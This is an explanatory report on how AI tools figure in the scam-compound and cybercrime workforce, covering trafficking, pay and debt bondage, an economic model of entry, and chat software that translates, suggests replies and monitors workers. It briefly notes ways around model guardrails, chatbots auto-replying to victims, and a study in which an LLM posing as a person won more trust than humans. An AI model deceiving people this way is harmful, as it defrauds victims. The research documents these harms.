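# AI tools and the global labor market for cybercrime and online fraud

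## The jobs in online crime and how people come to do them

Cybercrime and online fraud overlap and have their own labor market. Cybercrime, in the narrow sense, is crime against computers and networks, such as break-ins, data theft, and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Online fraud is deceiving people over the internet into handing over money, and it requires little or no hacking. Workers range from programmers who sell their products on underground forums to captives in guarded compounds who type scripted messages to strangers. Scam operations centered on Southeast Asia alone have at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, according to estimates in *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

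Governments often divide online crimes as McGuire and Dowling (2013) did in *Cyber crime*, written for the British Home Office, into "cyber-dependent" crimes, which nobody could commit without a computer, and "cyber-enabled" ones, which are older crimes such as fraud and theft that computers spread further. Police and researchers often call both cybercrime. Lusthaus (2024), in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*, a review of the research, doubts that the two can be separated in practice. A gang that writes software to steal bank logins still has to trick people into installing it and then get the money out, so hacking for profit nearly always involves fraud, theft or extortion. That is a fair description of the crimes, but the distinction is more useful for describing the workers, because writing the software and tricking the user are different jobs that people come to in different ways.

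### Who does what

The best-documented workplace in online fraud is the scam compound, a guarded site where many workers carry out fraud under quotas. Compounds typically run romance-baiting scams (also known as pig butchering), in which a scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks of chat before steering the victim to a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, partly from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched.

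In that division, 87% of the staff were chat workers, and the other 13% were closers, managers, launderers and technical staff. Chat workers send the opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and find out the target's age, job, family and investment experience. They drop the poor and the suspicious and chat with the rest for weeks, following a script. Once a victim trusts them, they must hand the conversation to a closer, a senior worker who gets the victim onto a fake investment site, lets a few small withdrawals go through, presses for larger sums, and invents fees when the victim wants the money back. The 87% figure comes from a single division and may differ elsewhere, but the insiders agreed that beginners do not handle the final stage. Programming is a small part of the business. One survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment site, including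 source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

Recruiters find the chat workers, and according to OHCHR most of the people they bring in have false information about the work, the conditions or both. Hacking groups recruit differently. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes online forums as the main way in for aspiring criminals, with tutorials, vetting and job offers. Some ransomware groups look there for skilled partners. Lusthaus points to Dutch research on phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), in which gangs found many of their members offline, through existing local ties.

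Both trades need money launderers. Money mules are at the bottom, receiving stolen funds in their own accounts and passing them on. Herders manage the mules, and a leader manages the herders. Scam proceeds typically move from mule accounts into cryptocurrency, through brokers, and back into ordinary banks.

Most of the remaining jobs are in hacking. Programmers write malicious software, and tool sellers sell it or rent it out. An access seller, whom police call an "initial access broker", obtains a way into a company's network, such as a working login, and sells it to someone else who carries out the attack. The buyer is often an affiliate, a freelancer who attacks victims with a ransomware group's software in return for a share of the ransom. Affiliates of Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, keep 80 to 85% of each ransom, Europol reports, and the rival group LockBit sold access to the newest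 version of its software for about $500.

### How hacking became a set of rented services

In the 1980s a hacker had to do most of these jobs alone. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a tiny population of fairly skilled enthusiasts who built their own tools. During the 1990s beginners gathered around them and ran other people's programs with little idea of how they worked. A market for the programs then developed. Because the programs were hard to use, buyers kept needing help, and sellers found they earned more by renting out access with support included than by selling the programs. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and services to people who could not build them.

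Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, appeared in 2007 and first sold for several thousand dollars a copy, according to *Cybercrime is (often) boring* by Collier, Clayton and colleagues. Buyers had to tailor it to each bank and spread it themselves. After the source code leaked, the market for copies disappeared, and people in the trade began charging a monthly fee to set Zeus up and maintain it. Another service is the "booter", a website that knocks a target offline for a fee. Booters found a mass market among online gamers who wanted to disconnect their opponents. Customers need no technical skill. The people behind the sites rent servers, move to new ones when a hosting company throws them out, take payments, and answer customers who cannot work out how to use the service.

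Much of the work in online crime is dull office work. Moderators on criminal forums screen posts and ban troublemakers, either unpaid or, often, for around $20 a month. Competent server managers are scarce, and when one gets bored and leaves, a booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) can quickly lose its customers. Collier and colleagues drew this account from forum posts and eleven interviews, all with people around booters, so it describes the low end of the trade better than it describes ransomware groups.

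Renting also lowered the skill barrier, meaning what a newcomer must be able to do before a given crime is feasible. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a fall to "near zero". For a good deal of cybercrime, rental services had already made it possible for unskilled people to take part, which is what people now fear AI will do. A beginner who could use a chatbot to write a crude attack program can instead rent a finished one.

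### The AI terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, translates, converses and produces code. ChatGPT runs on one. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. The model writes a command, such as one to read or change a file, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats.

Guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests, work best on requests that look harmful. Gressel and colleagues point out that a chat worker who asks for a warm message in Portuguese is not asking for anything objectionable, and the harm emerges only over the whole conversation. Users can also get around guardrails by retraining an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond its developer's control.

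Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI tool than without it. Augmentation means that AI makes a worker more productive, as when a chat worker uses an LLM to translate messages. Substitution means that AI does the work in the worker's place, as when an AI agent runs the conversation alone. Augmentation can also reduce the number of jobs if one worker with an LLM handles as many victims as several did before.

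### The entry condition

The standard economic explanation of why people take up this work comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits.

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Y is the income from the offense, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the satisfaction a person draws from a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, U is just the money, and the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Now split Y into the takings, weighted by the chance of getting them, and the cost of trying. With q and F in place of p and f, a person enters if

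s × R − c − q × F > w

where s is the chance of success, R the takings, c the cost of tools and learning, q the chance of punishment, F the cost of that punishment, and w legal pay.

In an invented example, a newcomer considering a month of small-time fraud has a one in ten chance of landing a victim worth $4,000. Tools and learning cost $150. The chance of punishment is one in a hundred, and punishment would cost $10,000 in lost earnings and freedom. The expected gain is $400 − $150 − $100 = $150. Legal work pays $200, so the newcomer stays out, but small changes in these numbers are enough to reverse that decision.

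| What changes | Expected gain from fraud | Legal pay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 − 150 − 100 = 150 | 200 | Stays out |
| An LLM teaches and translates; c falls to $60 | 400 − 60 − 100 = 240 | 200 | Enters |
| Better messages raise s to 0.12 | 480 − 150 − 100 = 230 | 200 | Enters |
| AI takes over legal work; w falls to $120 | 400 − 150 − 100 = 150 | 120 | Enters |
| c falls to $60, but newcomers crowd in and R falls to $3,000 | 300 − 60 − 100 = 140 | 200 | Stays out |
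| c falls to $60, but police double q to 0.02 | 400 − 60 − 200 = 140 | 200 | Stays out |

AI could change most of these terms, and not all in the same direction. R might rise for a fraudster who can use AI to write to richer victims abroad, then fall once thousands of others do the same. The effect on q is unclear, since automation removes accomplices who might talk, but an account with an AI company leaves records. F depends mainly on the courts, but Becker noted that prison costs more to someone who could have earned more outside. A fall in legal pay therefore makes crime more attractive by lowering both w and F.

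The condition also helps explain where cybercrime is concentrated. Lusthaus attributes the former Soviet Union's strength in malicious software to good technical education and a large hacking community (low c), few openings in the technology sector (low w), and corruption that keeps the police away (low q).

The condition is a simplification, partly because people differ in their taste for risk. Becker thought the American crime data of his day suggested that offenders on balance like risk, because the likelihood of conviction seemed to deter them more than the severity of punishment. People who like risk will accept crime that pays worse than a legal job. Becker also counted psychic income as part of Y, which may help explain why someone would moderate a forum for $20 a month. People also act on what they believe s and R to be, so a newcomer who overestimates what a chatbot can do will still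 enter, and will keep trying at least until a few months have passed without income.

None of this applies to workers held under guard. OHCHR regards people deceived, coerced or threatened into scam work as victims of trafficking, and under the international definition their consent is legally irrelevant. Many of them compared a promised salary with pay at home when they took the job, but the promise was false and nobody mentioned the crime. From then on, the operator weighs what a captive brings in against the cost of acquiring, housing and guarding that person, and compares the result with the next cheapest way of sending the same messages. What the worker could earn in a legal job does not enter this calculation. Compounds also buy and sell workers among themselves, so a captive has a market price.

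Cheaper AI tools can make captive workers more profitable or unnecessary, though insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for AI models. The tools do not tempt captives into crime, but they can still tempt the managers and closers who came by choice.

### Where the evidence comes from

Police statistics capture little online crime. McGuire and Dowling found that British businesses in four sectors told the police about only 2% of the online crime they experienced. Researchers rely on other sources, each of which leaves some people out.

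Researchers mainly interview people who have escaped the compounds. Of the 145 insiders in the compound study, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and interviewed only people who were safe and mentally stable. The sample therefore leaves out workers still inside and probably includes too few willing workers, who have less reason to approach a charity. OHCHR, which interviewed 19 victims, adds that authorities often fail to screen the people they release, so even basic data on the workforce are limited.

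In 2025, leaks exposed the internal chat logs of the ransomware group BlackBasta and LockBit's negotiations with its victims. Europol notes that closed groups that write their own software and carry out their own attacks rarely turn up in such leaks, because they buy fewer services from others and leave fewer traces.

Hughes and colleagues drew on more than 100 million forum posts spanning over 15 years. They studied the open underground, where newcomers gather, but not organized crime groups or state hackers. Captive chat workers also have little reason to post on these forums.

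AI companies also publish accounts of users they have banned. Unlike boasts on forums, these accounts record what people did with a model, but they omit users the company failed to notice and people who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The companies generally keep the underlying data private. Hughes and colleagues warn that reports from security firms should be read with similar care, because the firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

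## Recruitment, pay and coercion in scam compounds

In February 2026, OHCHR published an estimate of at least 300,000 scam workers from 66 countries. It did no count of its own, but took the 300,000 from earlier estimates of the whole workforce, including managers and people who came by choice. Two months later, *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), a Myanmar Witness study based on satellite images and social media posts, described all 300,000 as "forced to work", which nobody has established. The figure of 66 countries comes from INTERPOL (2025) and refers only to trafficking victims.

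OHCHR also places 74% of all compounds in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and cites INTERPOL for this. In INTERPOL's own announcement, however, 74% is the share of trafficking victims taken to Southeast Asia, based on its notices from the previous five years. Both statements may be true, but the matching figures would be an unlikely coincidence. On either reading, the region is the center of the industry.

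### Who the recruits are and why they accept

OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors remotely between July and September 2025 and surveyed them about their recruitment. They came from ten countries, including Bangladesh, China, South Africa and Syria, and all but two had entered the compounds since 2023. OHCHR also drew on statements from 15 other survivors, published testimony from 30 more, and 14 interviews with police, aid groups and other experts. The percentages in its report come only from the survey, in which each person accounts for about five percentage points, so counts give a fairer picture.

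Eleven of the 19 had a degree, and one had only primary schooling. Early accounts described the typical recruit as a multilingual graduate, but experts told OHCHR that recruiters now take people from a much wider range of backgrounds, including some who cannot use a phone. Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else’s Property* (2025) describes Haoyu, a 16-year-old Chinese boy who could not type when he reached a compound in Cambodia. His manager gave him two weeks to learn and made him deliver food in the meantime.

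Most of the 19 recruits needed money. Nine had no job or only part-time work when they received the offer, and 13 said the promised salary was the most important or a very important reason for accepting it. Many had family debts or medical bills to pay. One woman from the Philippines had applied for more than 100 jobs without success when a scam operation replied to her immediately.

Trust mattered about as much as money. Seven of the 19 knew and trusted the recruiter, and another seven heard about the job from someone they trusted. In a study of 62 survivors by Ivan Franceschini and colleagues, 79% had found the job through acquaintances. Some of these go-betweens did not know the job was a scam. A Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about a restaurant job, and a friend who really did work in Cambodia told her the hiring process sounded normal. Others knowingly helped the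 recruiters, including an Indian man's friend from his village, who called him on video to show him the office. INTERPOL has seen recruiters use AI to write convincing job advertisements, but these accounts suggest that a friend's recommendation is often what persuades people.

The remaining five found the job through their own searches on social media. Recruiters put such applicants through several interviews, or typing tests over Zoom. Adam, one of the 58 survivors of Cambodian compounds whom Amnesty International interviewed, had an in-person job interview at an office in Kuala Lumpur. Another survivor, Gelila, responded to an advertisement for office work that offered $1,200 to $1,500 a month plus incentives, with flight, housing and four meals a day. Experts told OHCHR that the syndicates have learned to keep the promised salary believable, because a very high one makes people suspicious.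 Several survivors were also told that they could leave after a trial period.

Workers inside the compounds also do some of the recruiting. One Vietnamese survivor heard he could earn $300 to $500 for each new person, and another described managers announcing rewards of up to $2,000 at morning assemblies. A third learned he could leave only if he found two people to take his place.

Few of these people receive warnings, and those who do may disregard them. Fifteen of the 19 did not know that scam compounds existed. A woman from China signed forms about the risk of trafficking in Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand when she applied for her passport, but did not read them. A Vietnamese man dismissed rumors about compounds because he thought the compounds were all abroad and his job was in Vietnam.

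### From job offer to desk

Randall Hansen, who studies migration at the University of Toronto, tells the story of a man named Akshit in *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds*. They met outside the Indian embassy in Phnom Penh. Akshit was in his early thirties, spoke perfect English and had worked in banks and call centers. In 2024 a friend told him about a job in Cambodia at twice his Indian pay. After a short interview he paid $500 to fly to Phnom Penh. A car took him to the coastal city of Sihanoukville, where he got a welcome bag and a nice room in an apartment block. The block was a scam compound, and his recruiter had sold him to it for $5,000.

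Akshit worked in a team of eight that targeted people mainly in southern India, chatting in English and Hindi. The chats ran from 10:30 a.m. to 2 a.m., seven days a week, and latecomers were fined. The team divided the work much like the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues reconstructed, but moved faster. Workers chatted with a victim for three or four days, rather than weeks, before a closer, or "killer", asked for a first investment of around $250. The total invested was usually a few thousand dollars. Akshit moved between all the jobs, including closing, which the Myanmar division left to senior staff.

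His journey was also more comfortable than most. Of the 58 survivors Amnesty International interviewed, nine entered Cambodia through official border points on tickets that recruiters had bought, while 48 crossed unofficially, often at night. Some thought they were going to a job in China and learned they were in Cambodia only after arriving. Entering without papers made them easier to control, since managers could threaten them with arrest.

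The sale often comes as a surprise to the person sold. Hongxi, a 19-year-old from China, learned on arrival in the Cambodian border town of Bavet that the compound had bought him for $4,500 and that he now owed it that money. Thirty-two of the 58 had been sold, seen someone else sold, or heard managers threaten to sell them. Traffickers do not always have a buyer waiting. One compound turned away a 15-year-old girl, and her traffickers sold her to another.

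Once they start work, these workers are in forced criminality, meaning that others coerce them into committing crimes for someone else's profit. Managers can then use those crimes to threaten them. Hongxi's manager threatened to send police in China photographs of Hongxi running scams if he tried to escape or contact the police. Compounds also enforce quotas with violence. Adam described three-second electric shocks for workers who missed their targets. Of the 58, 45 had suffered torture or other ill-treatment, or had seen or heard it.

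### How the promised wage shrinks

Everyone in Akshit's team had to bring in $10,000 a month. Those who did received $800 plus a gradually rising share of anything above the target, and those who missed it got less, or nothing. Someone who hit the target exactly and worked the full hours earned about $1.70 an hour. Akshit showed Hansen payroll sheets with a few payouts of more than $5,000 and many in the low hundreds, which meant that many workers were bringing in only a few thousand dollars.

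That target may be fairly typical. A Bangladeshi man told OHCHR that managers made him sign an 18-month contract to bring in $200,000, or about $11,000 a month. A Thai survivor reported a target of $9,500 a day, so much higher that it may have applied to a whole team.

Operators then make deductions. They often pay for a recruit's travel and treat that cost, along with the purchase price, as a debt the worker must pay off. On Akshit's terms, a worker who owed Hongxi's $4,500 and hit the target every month would need nearly six months to clear the debt, even if the operator added nothing to it. On $300 a month, it would take 15 months.

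Operators add to workers' debts. People interviewed by OHCHR described points systems under which they lost money for minor infractions, and new "debts" whenever they missed a monthly quota. Other researchers have recorded charges for "air-breathing" and for wear on the keyboard and the floor. One report put the price of a single painkiller at $50. Survivors often told Amnesty International that managers raised their debts arbitrarily until no amount of work could pay them off.

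Some workers have to pay to leave. One of OHCHR's interviewees paid over $3,000 for release, and managers asked another for $4,500, supposedly to cover recruitment and living costs. Chao, a Taiwanese man whose case Amnesty International documented, had to work for at least two years or pay $30,000. Ransom demands have reached $100,000, and traffickers have made families watch torture over video calls to get them to pay. Compounds can therefore profit from holding a worker who earns little from scams if the family has savings or can borrow.

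Some workers go home poorer than when they left. The family of one Bangladeshi survivor mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay the recruiter $3,000. Yeruo, a 14-year-old from China, expected a job in his own country paying $1,570 a month. He received no pay, and his family had to buy his release.

Accounts differ on how many workers are paid at all. At least 50 of the 58 survivors Amnesty International interviewed said they received nothing. Most of OHCHR's interviewees received some money, though none got the full salary they had been promised, and Hansen describes a system of "paid but forced labor". The accounts probably differ partly because they drew on different workers. Amnesty International's group included children, and people held so that operators could scan their faces and open bank accounts, work that earns no commission. Hansen's payroll sheets came from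 a single worker. It would make sense for operators to pay chat workers something, since violence can force people to work 15 hours at a desk but is a poor way to get them to charm victims.

### Compound pay and pay at home

Job offers can far exceed what recruits earn at home. Akshit was offered twice his pay in India. A Bangladeshi engineer in a textile factory told OHCHR that the salary promised for a computer operator's job was more than five times his own. TIME's *Poppies to Pig-Butchering* describes a Malaysian real estate agent who in 2022 answered an advertisement for a casino job in Myanmar at $4,500 a month, seven times what she earned in Kuala Lumpur. These comparisons are the three recruits' own and may not reflect average wages in their countries.

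Actual pay in the compounds looks much worse. The $800 for a full target in Akshit's team was only a little more than the Malaysian agent's old salary, and the many payouts in the low hundreds were well below it. Akshit's shifts also came to about 465 hours a month, compared with roughly 208 in a job with six eight-hour days a week. Even if the compound had paid him double his Indian salary, as promised, he would have earned less per hour than in an ordinary six-day-a-week job at home.

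Legal pay also seems to affect where recruits come from. Lu Xiang Ri, a survivor who has spent more than four years working on cases in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, writes in *Coercion in Scam Labour Systems* (2025) that his records often include people from China, Vietnam, Malaysia, Taiwan, India, Bangladesh, Nepal and Indonesia, but rarely people from Singapore or Hong Kong. He attributes this to how much people in richer places would give up by going, which corresponds to a high w in the entry condition. But Taiwan is not poor, so debt, language and recruiters' contacts probably matter too. The pattern may also reflect who knows to ask him for help.

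### How many workers are there by choice

Akshit guessed that 40% of the people in his compound were there willingly and that they earned around $5,000 a month. Hansen warns that the figure may be exaggerated, and Akshit's payroll sheets give that warning some support. They list only a few payouts above $5,000, fewer than would be expected if 40% of workers earned around that much, though the sheets may leave out the best-paid staff. Because the guess covers only one compound, it would be a mistake to apply it to 300,000 people.

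By contrast, only two of Amnesty International's 58 survivors knew before they arrived that they would be working in scams. But this group, like the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, probably includes too few willing workers, so their share of the whole workforce is likely to be higher. Governments have not produced a better estimate. Lao authorities removed 6,364 people from one special economic zone between September 2022 and December 2024 and formally recognized 25 as trafficking victims, according to US State Department figures that OHCHR cites. Because there was so little screening, these figures are almost no guide to how many had come by choice. Released workers also have a reason to deny that they came willingly, because admitting it could lead to prosecution.

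Some people take the jobs knowing that the work is, or may be, illegal. A man from Myanmar, in hiding after he joined the civil disobedience movement, took a job in the border town of Shwe Kokko even after learning that it was scamming, because he saw no other option. Myanmar Witness cites reports of young people in Myanmar choosing scam work over military service. Lu describes workers from South and Southeast Asia who expect a modest monthly salary and know that the work may be illegal. They ask for help only later, when penalties and fees mean they cannot afford to leave.

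The highest-paid workers Lu has seen are Russian and Ukrainian women on fixed contracts, often for six months, at $5,000 to $6,000 a month. Akshit's figure for willing workers is close to this, so he may have been thinking of specialists like these. Lu says that even these women could not move about freely, but gives no number of cases for any of these groups.

Under the UN's Palermo Protocol of 2000, trafficking an adult requires an act, such as recruiting or transporting the person, a means, such as force, fraud or abuse of a vulnerable position, and the purpose of exploitation. Any of those means makes the victim's consent irrelevant, so a trafficker cannot use a signed contract like the Bangladeshi man's as a defense. For children, an act and the purpose of exploitation are enough, without proof of force or deception.

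Gang was one of the two people in Amnesty International's group who knew in advance that the work was scamming, and he also knew that compounds were sometimes violent. After he arrived, managers smashed his phone, beat him, moved him between compounds and finally demanded $25,000 to let him go. Amnesty International considers him a trafficking victim because he had agreed to scam people but not to be held captive. Someone who knew the job, received the agreed pay and could quit at any time would not normally fit the definition of a trafficking victim. INTERPOL also notes that not everyone committing fraud in a scam center is a trafficking victim.

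The same person can be in both positions at different times. Daniel, the other survivor who knew, got out of a compound in 2023 but later returned to the industry because he needed money and could not find work at home. For some months he was paid, unharmed and free to leave. Then his boss sold him to another compound, where he was locked in.

After release, survivors still face the pressures that made the first offer attractive. About 70% of the survivors in OHCHR's survey wanted to migrate again. One of them had worked alongside a Ugandan man who had no job or place to live when he went home, and who thought about returning to the compound because he could at least get food and earn a little there.

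## The AI tools scam workers use

Workers in scam compounds mostly use AI through office software. Chat workers use a program that shows many social media accounts in one window, translates incoming and outgoing messages, and suggests replies. Managers can read the same conversations in Chinese. The program sends the text to models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, so workers don't need an account with an AI company or experience with chatbots.

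### One worker's month at Tai Chang

AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an investigation with the American television series FRONTLINE, opens with the story of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India. Traffickers took him to Tai Chang, a scam compound in Myanmar, where he posed as "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift, he said, he chatted with more than 100 people at once across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month.

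He did this with a program called KT Smart Translation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of harms linked to AI, summarizes AP's reporting and adds that KT monitored his performance. He said his captors beat him for poor results and that he later paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release.

The worker cannot have talked with all 50,000 targets. Someone who keeps 100 chats going at once, each for four days, gets through about 750 in a month. Most of the 50,000 probably never answered his opening message, or he dropped them early. The number cannot be typical either, because if each of the estimated 300,000 people in the industry reached that many, they would contact 15 billion people a month, nearly twice the world's population.

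### How researchers studied the software

KT is one of two sets of tools that Di Girolamo (2026) examined in *Deceptive by Design* for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that researches security threats. The other is a suite of 13 products from a seller called 007TG. Di Girolamo, working with an AP reporter, first identified the programs through interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. He then downloaded KT and one of the 007TG programs and read the part of their code that runs on the user's computer. He also reviewed the sellers' websites, Telegram channels and domain registrations, company registers, and a 2024 advertisement for a freelance engineer to build another 007TG program.

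Such code shows which AI services a program can call, but not how often anyone calls them or what for. Di Girolamo does not say how many scammers he interviewed, so the study cannot show how common the tools are. 007TG shut down in December 2025, shortly before he finished the study. It blamed hackers, though he thinks police pressure is another possibility. KT's owners remain unknown. Its advertising names a Singapore company that does not appear in Singapore's register, and its websites carry testimonials that look invented, with photographs taken from other people's LinkedIn pages. These are reasons to be careful with claims known only from KT's marketing.

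Payment records are firmer evidence that criminals bought these products. The records link 007TG to at least four scam networks that together received at least $75 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), though nobody knows how much of that its software brought in. After AP shared its findings, OpenAI also found and banned three accounts that supported scams. But honest businesses may have been customers too. Both sellers advertised to Chinese companies that wanted to sell abroad, and AP notes that the software has legitimate uses. Its features are much like those of customer service software.

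### Translation, replies and fake identities

KT works with 14 social media platforms and translates over 100 languages through four services: Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago. Workers can hold several conversations in different languages at once. Language was not an absolute barrier before LLMs, since Google Translate dates from 2006. But the newer systems are better at informal chat, which matters in romance scams, and workers no longer have to copy each message into another window.

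007TG's equivalent, SCRM Champion, brings 15 platforms into one dashboard. Its AI assistant suggests what workers should write next and can also reply automatically, which takes over a small part of their job. It is not known how often compounds let it reply on its own. Di Girolamo found that the assistant connects to OpenAI's models, but encryption kept him from finding out which ones.

Some workers also use ChatGPT without special software. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held by traffickers for four months in KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, saw criminals there use AI for large-scale fraud, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025).

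Scammers must be able to answer questions about the professions they claim, such as engineering. KT includes a role-play chatbot that users can give information about a profession. It stores this information and suggests replies that fit the character. A second chatbot searches the web, a third runs on Gemini, and a fourth takes bug reports.

Di Girolamo identified the role-play model as GPT-4 by asking the chatbot which model it ran on. This is weak evidence because chatbots often get that wrong. If the answer was right, the tool used a model from 2023, and much stronger models have come out since.

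All four chatbots also answer in Chinese by default, even when the question is in another language. Di Girolamo suggests that the role-play bot may let people with little education pass as experts. That is plausible for Chinese-speaking staff, but someone like Koorimannil would have had to translate the bot's advice before using it.

Software also tracks victims. In the 2024 advertisement, 007TG sought a system that would let scammers see whether a colleague had already contacted a person, and share and export lists of targets. The finished product may have differed, though SCRM Champion did advertise automatic transfers and follow-ups. Shared records suit the division of labor in compounds, where chat workers pass victims to closers, because a closer who can read the earlier messages does not have to ask the chat worker what "Ella" has already told the victim.

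### Watching the workers

Most managers are Chinese, and they cannot read much of what workers from dozens of countries write. KT keeps the chat logs and can translate them into Chinese at any time, so a manager who speaks only Chinese can check what an Indian worker, posing as a Singaporean, has told a farmer in Kyrgyzstan. The 2024 advertisement asked for a similar function, one that translates a message back into its original language, presumably so that someone could check it.

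007TG sold a separate program, CloudSeven, for supervising employees. It takes screenshots of their desktops at random, records their working hours and, according to its website, produces AI-written reports on their behavior. Di Girolamo found connections in the program's code to more than 20 AI models and providers from the United States, France and China. A customer could pick whichever model suited a task, or switch if one became unavailable.

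His summary connects the 20 models to the reports on staff, but the details support a weaker claim. A separate file handles the monitoring, and he could not determine which AI models, if any, that file uses. The list also mixes models, such as Claude and Llama, with companies that host other firms' models, such as Azure and Fireworks. He chose CloudSeven from the 13 products because data on it was available, and he describes no particular compound that used it. CloudSeven may therefore show only what a manager could buy.

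SCRM Champion also advertised performance reports and "sentiment analysis", which tracks changes in the emotional tone of a victim's replies. Di Girolamo infers from the advertising that managers could use this to see which workers are winning people over.

Koorimannil's account is better evidence, because it describes software and punishment in the same workplace. KT tracked his performance, and his captors beat him when he did badly. Supervisors with batons were still there, so in his case the software gave them more information but did not replace them.

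### Job advertisements and debt records in Poipet

Workers in the compounds also use AI for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned earlier that year after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI judged that the network was very likely in Cambodia and probably in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border that press reports often link to scam compounds.

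Much of the use was ordinary fraud. The accounts' users created dating profiles and fake investment experts, translated messages to victims, and made images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious crimes. The network ran romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams, often combining them in one operation.

Other requests came from people managing a workforce. They advertised "chatter" jobs in Poipet on social media, offering flights, food, housing and immigration papers, much like the offer Gelila answered. They drafted internal announcements and translated messages between staff. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. Some conversations touched on apparent detention and escape attempts,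 and on whether people trafficked into scam work could face prosecution.

These records match what survivors have told OHCHR and Amnesty International about debt, and they are valuable because they come from the management side and were not written for an interviewer. OpenAI says it cannot determine any individual's circumstances, so the records do not show how many of the network's workers were captives. It also does not report how many accounts or staff the network had. Based on the scammers' messages, it estimates that the operation may have interacted with hundreds of targets. That is far fewer than Koorimannil's 50,000, but OpenAI sees only what passed through ChatGPT, and the two counts probably measure different things.

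The Poipet advertisements also help in judging INTERPOL's warning about AI-written job offers. With AI, a manager can now produce a polished advertisement in a recruit's own language in minutes. But most of the survivors in OHCHR's survey found the job through someone they trusted. Better advertisements therefore mainly help recruiters reach the minority who search for work online, unless go-betweens pass the advertisements on, as the Thai woman's partner did.

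### What the tools change for the workforce

The tools let people write to victims in languages they do not know. It is harder to establish whether recruiters have changed whom they hire as a result. Di Girolamo writes that operators can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills, but his cited source is an announcement of another organization's report on AI and trafficking, and the claim does not appear to be based on his own interviews.

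KT's menus are better evidence. They come in about a dozen languages, including Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic and Oromo from Ethiopia, and Mizo from northeastern India. These are unlikely choices for reaching rich victims, and KT's website presents them as support for employees from many countries. Its developers evidently expected some customers' staff to be more comfortable in Mizo than in Chinese or English. In Poipet, managers also used ChatGPT to translate messages between staff, so a compound can now employ people who share no language with their supervisors.

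The evidence on recruiting points partly the other way. AP's *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026) reports that Amy Pope, head of the UN's migration agency, said in July 2026 that the gangs were recruiting people who often speak English very well and often have graduate degrees. Experts told OHCHR that the range of recruits had become much wider. AI lowers the minimum skills that an operator has to accept, but an operator who can get a graduate will still take one, and unemployed graduates are the people most likely to apply for an office job abroad. English speakers may also find it easier to ask an international agency for help, which would make them more visible to it.

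The part of the claim about education is weaker. Only the role-play chatbot is directly relevant to it, and nobody has shown that an operator hired a less educated person because of the chatbot. A compound in Cambodia was willing to take Haoyu at 16, before he could type, and his story does not involve a chatbot.

It is safer to conclude that each worker reaches more people. Akshit's team wrote to people mainly in southern India, in English and Hindi, whereas Koorimannil wrote to people in at least 17 countries. But the two men worked in different compounds, so comparing them proves little, and part of the difference would remain without AI because a program can send bulk messages from many accounts without an LLM. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the matter, the number of victims per worker in one compound before and after it adopted these tools.

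There is no sign that workers share in the gains from AI tools. Managers set the quotas, and a captive who reaches ten times as many people can face a higher quota the next month. Operators' gains are also limited, because compounds compete for the same victims, and people who get a dozen messages from strangers every week presumably learn to ignore them.

The claim that AI tools make supervision cheaper is mostly an inference. Automatic screenshots and translated logs should let one manager watch more people, and in the Poipet accounts managers hand clerical work to ChatGPT. But none of the evidence includes what the software cost or how many supervisors a compound employed before and after adopting it. The savings are probably largest in compounds with many nationalities, which would otherwise need bilingual team leaders to read the chats. The software is therefore more likely to replace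 a team leader who was promoted from chat work and speaks the workers' language than a guard.

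## Whether a chatbot can do a scam worker's job

The software in the compounds translates messages and suggests replies, but a worker still has to send them. Gressel and colleagues studied whether an LLM could do that work alone. They interviewed insiders and ran a trial in which volunteers texted for a week with two strangers, a person and an AI posing as one. The volunteers trusted the AI more and did what it asked more often. The trial is good evidence that an LLM can keep up this kind of conversation, but only weak evidence that it does so better than a real scammer, because the trial was small and the human partners were university employees.

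### Hook, line and sinker

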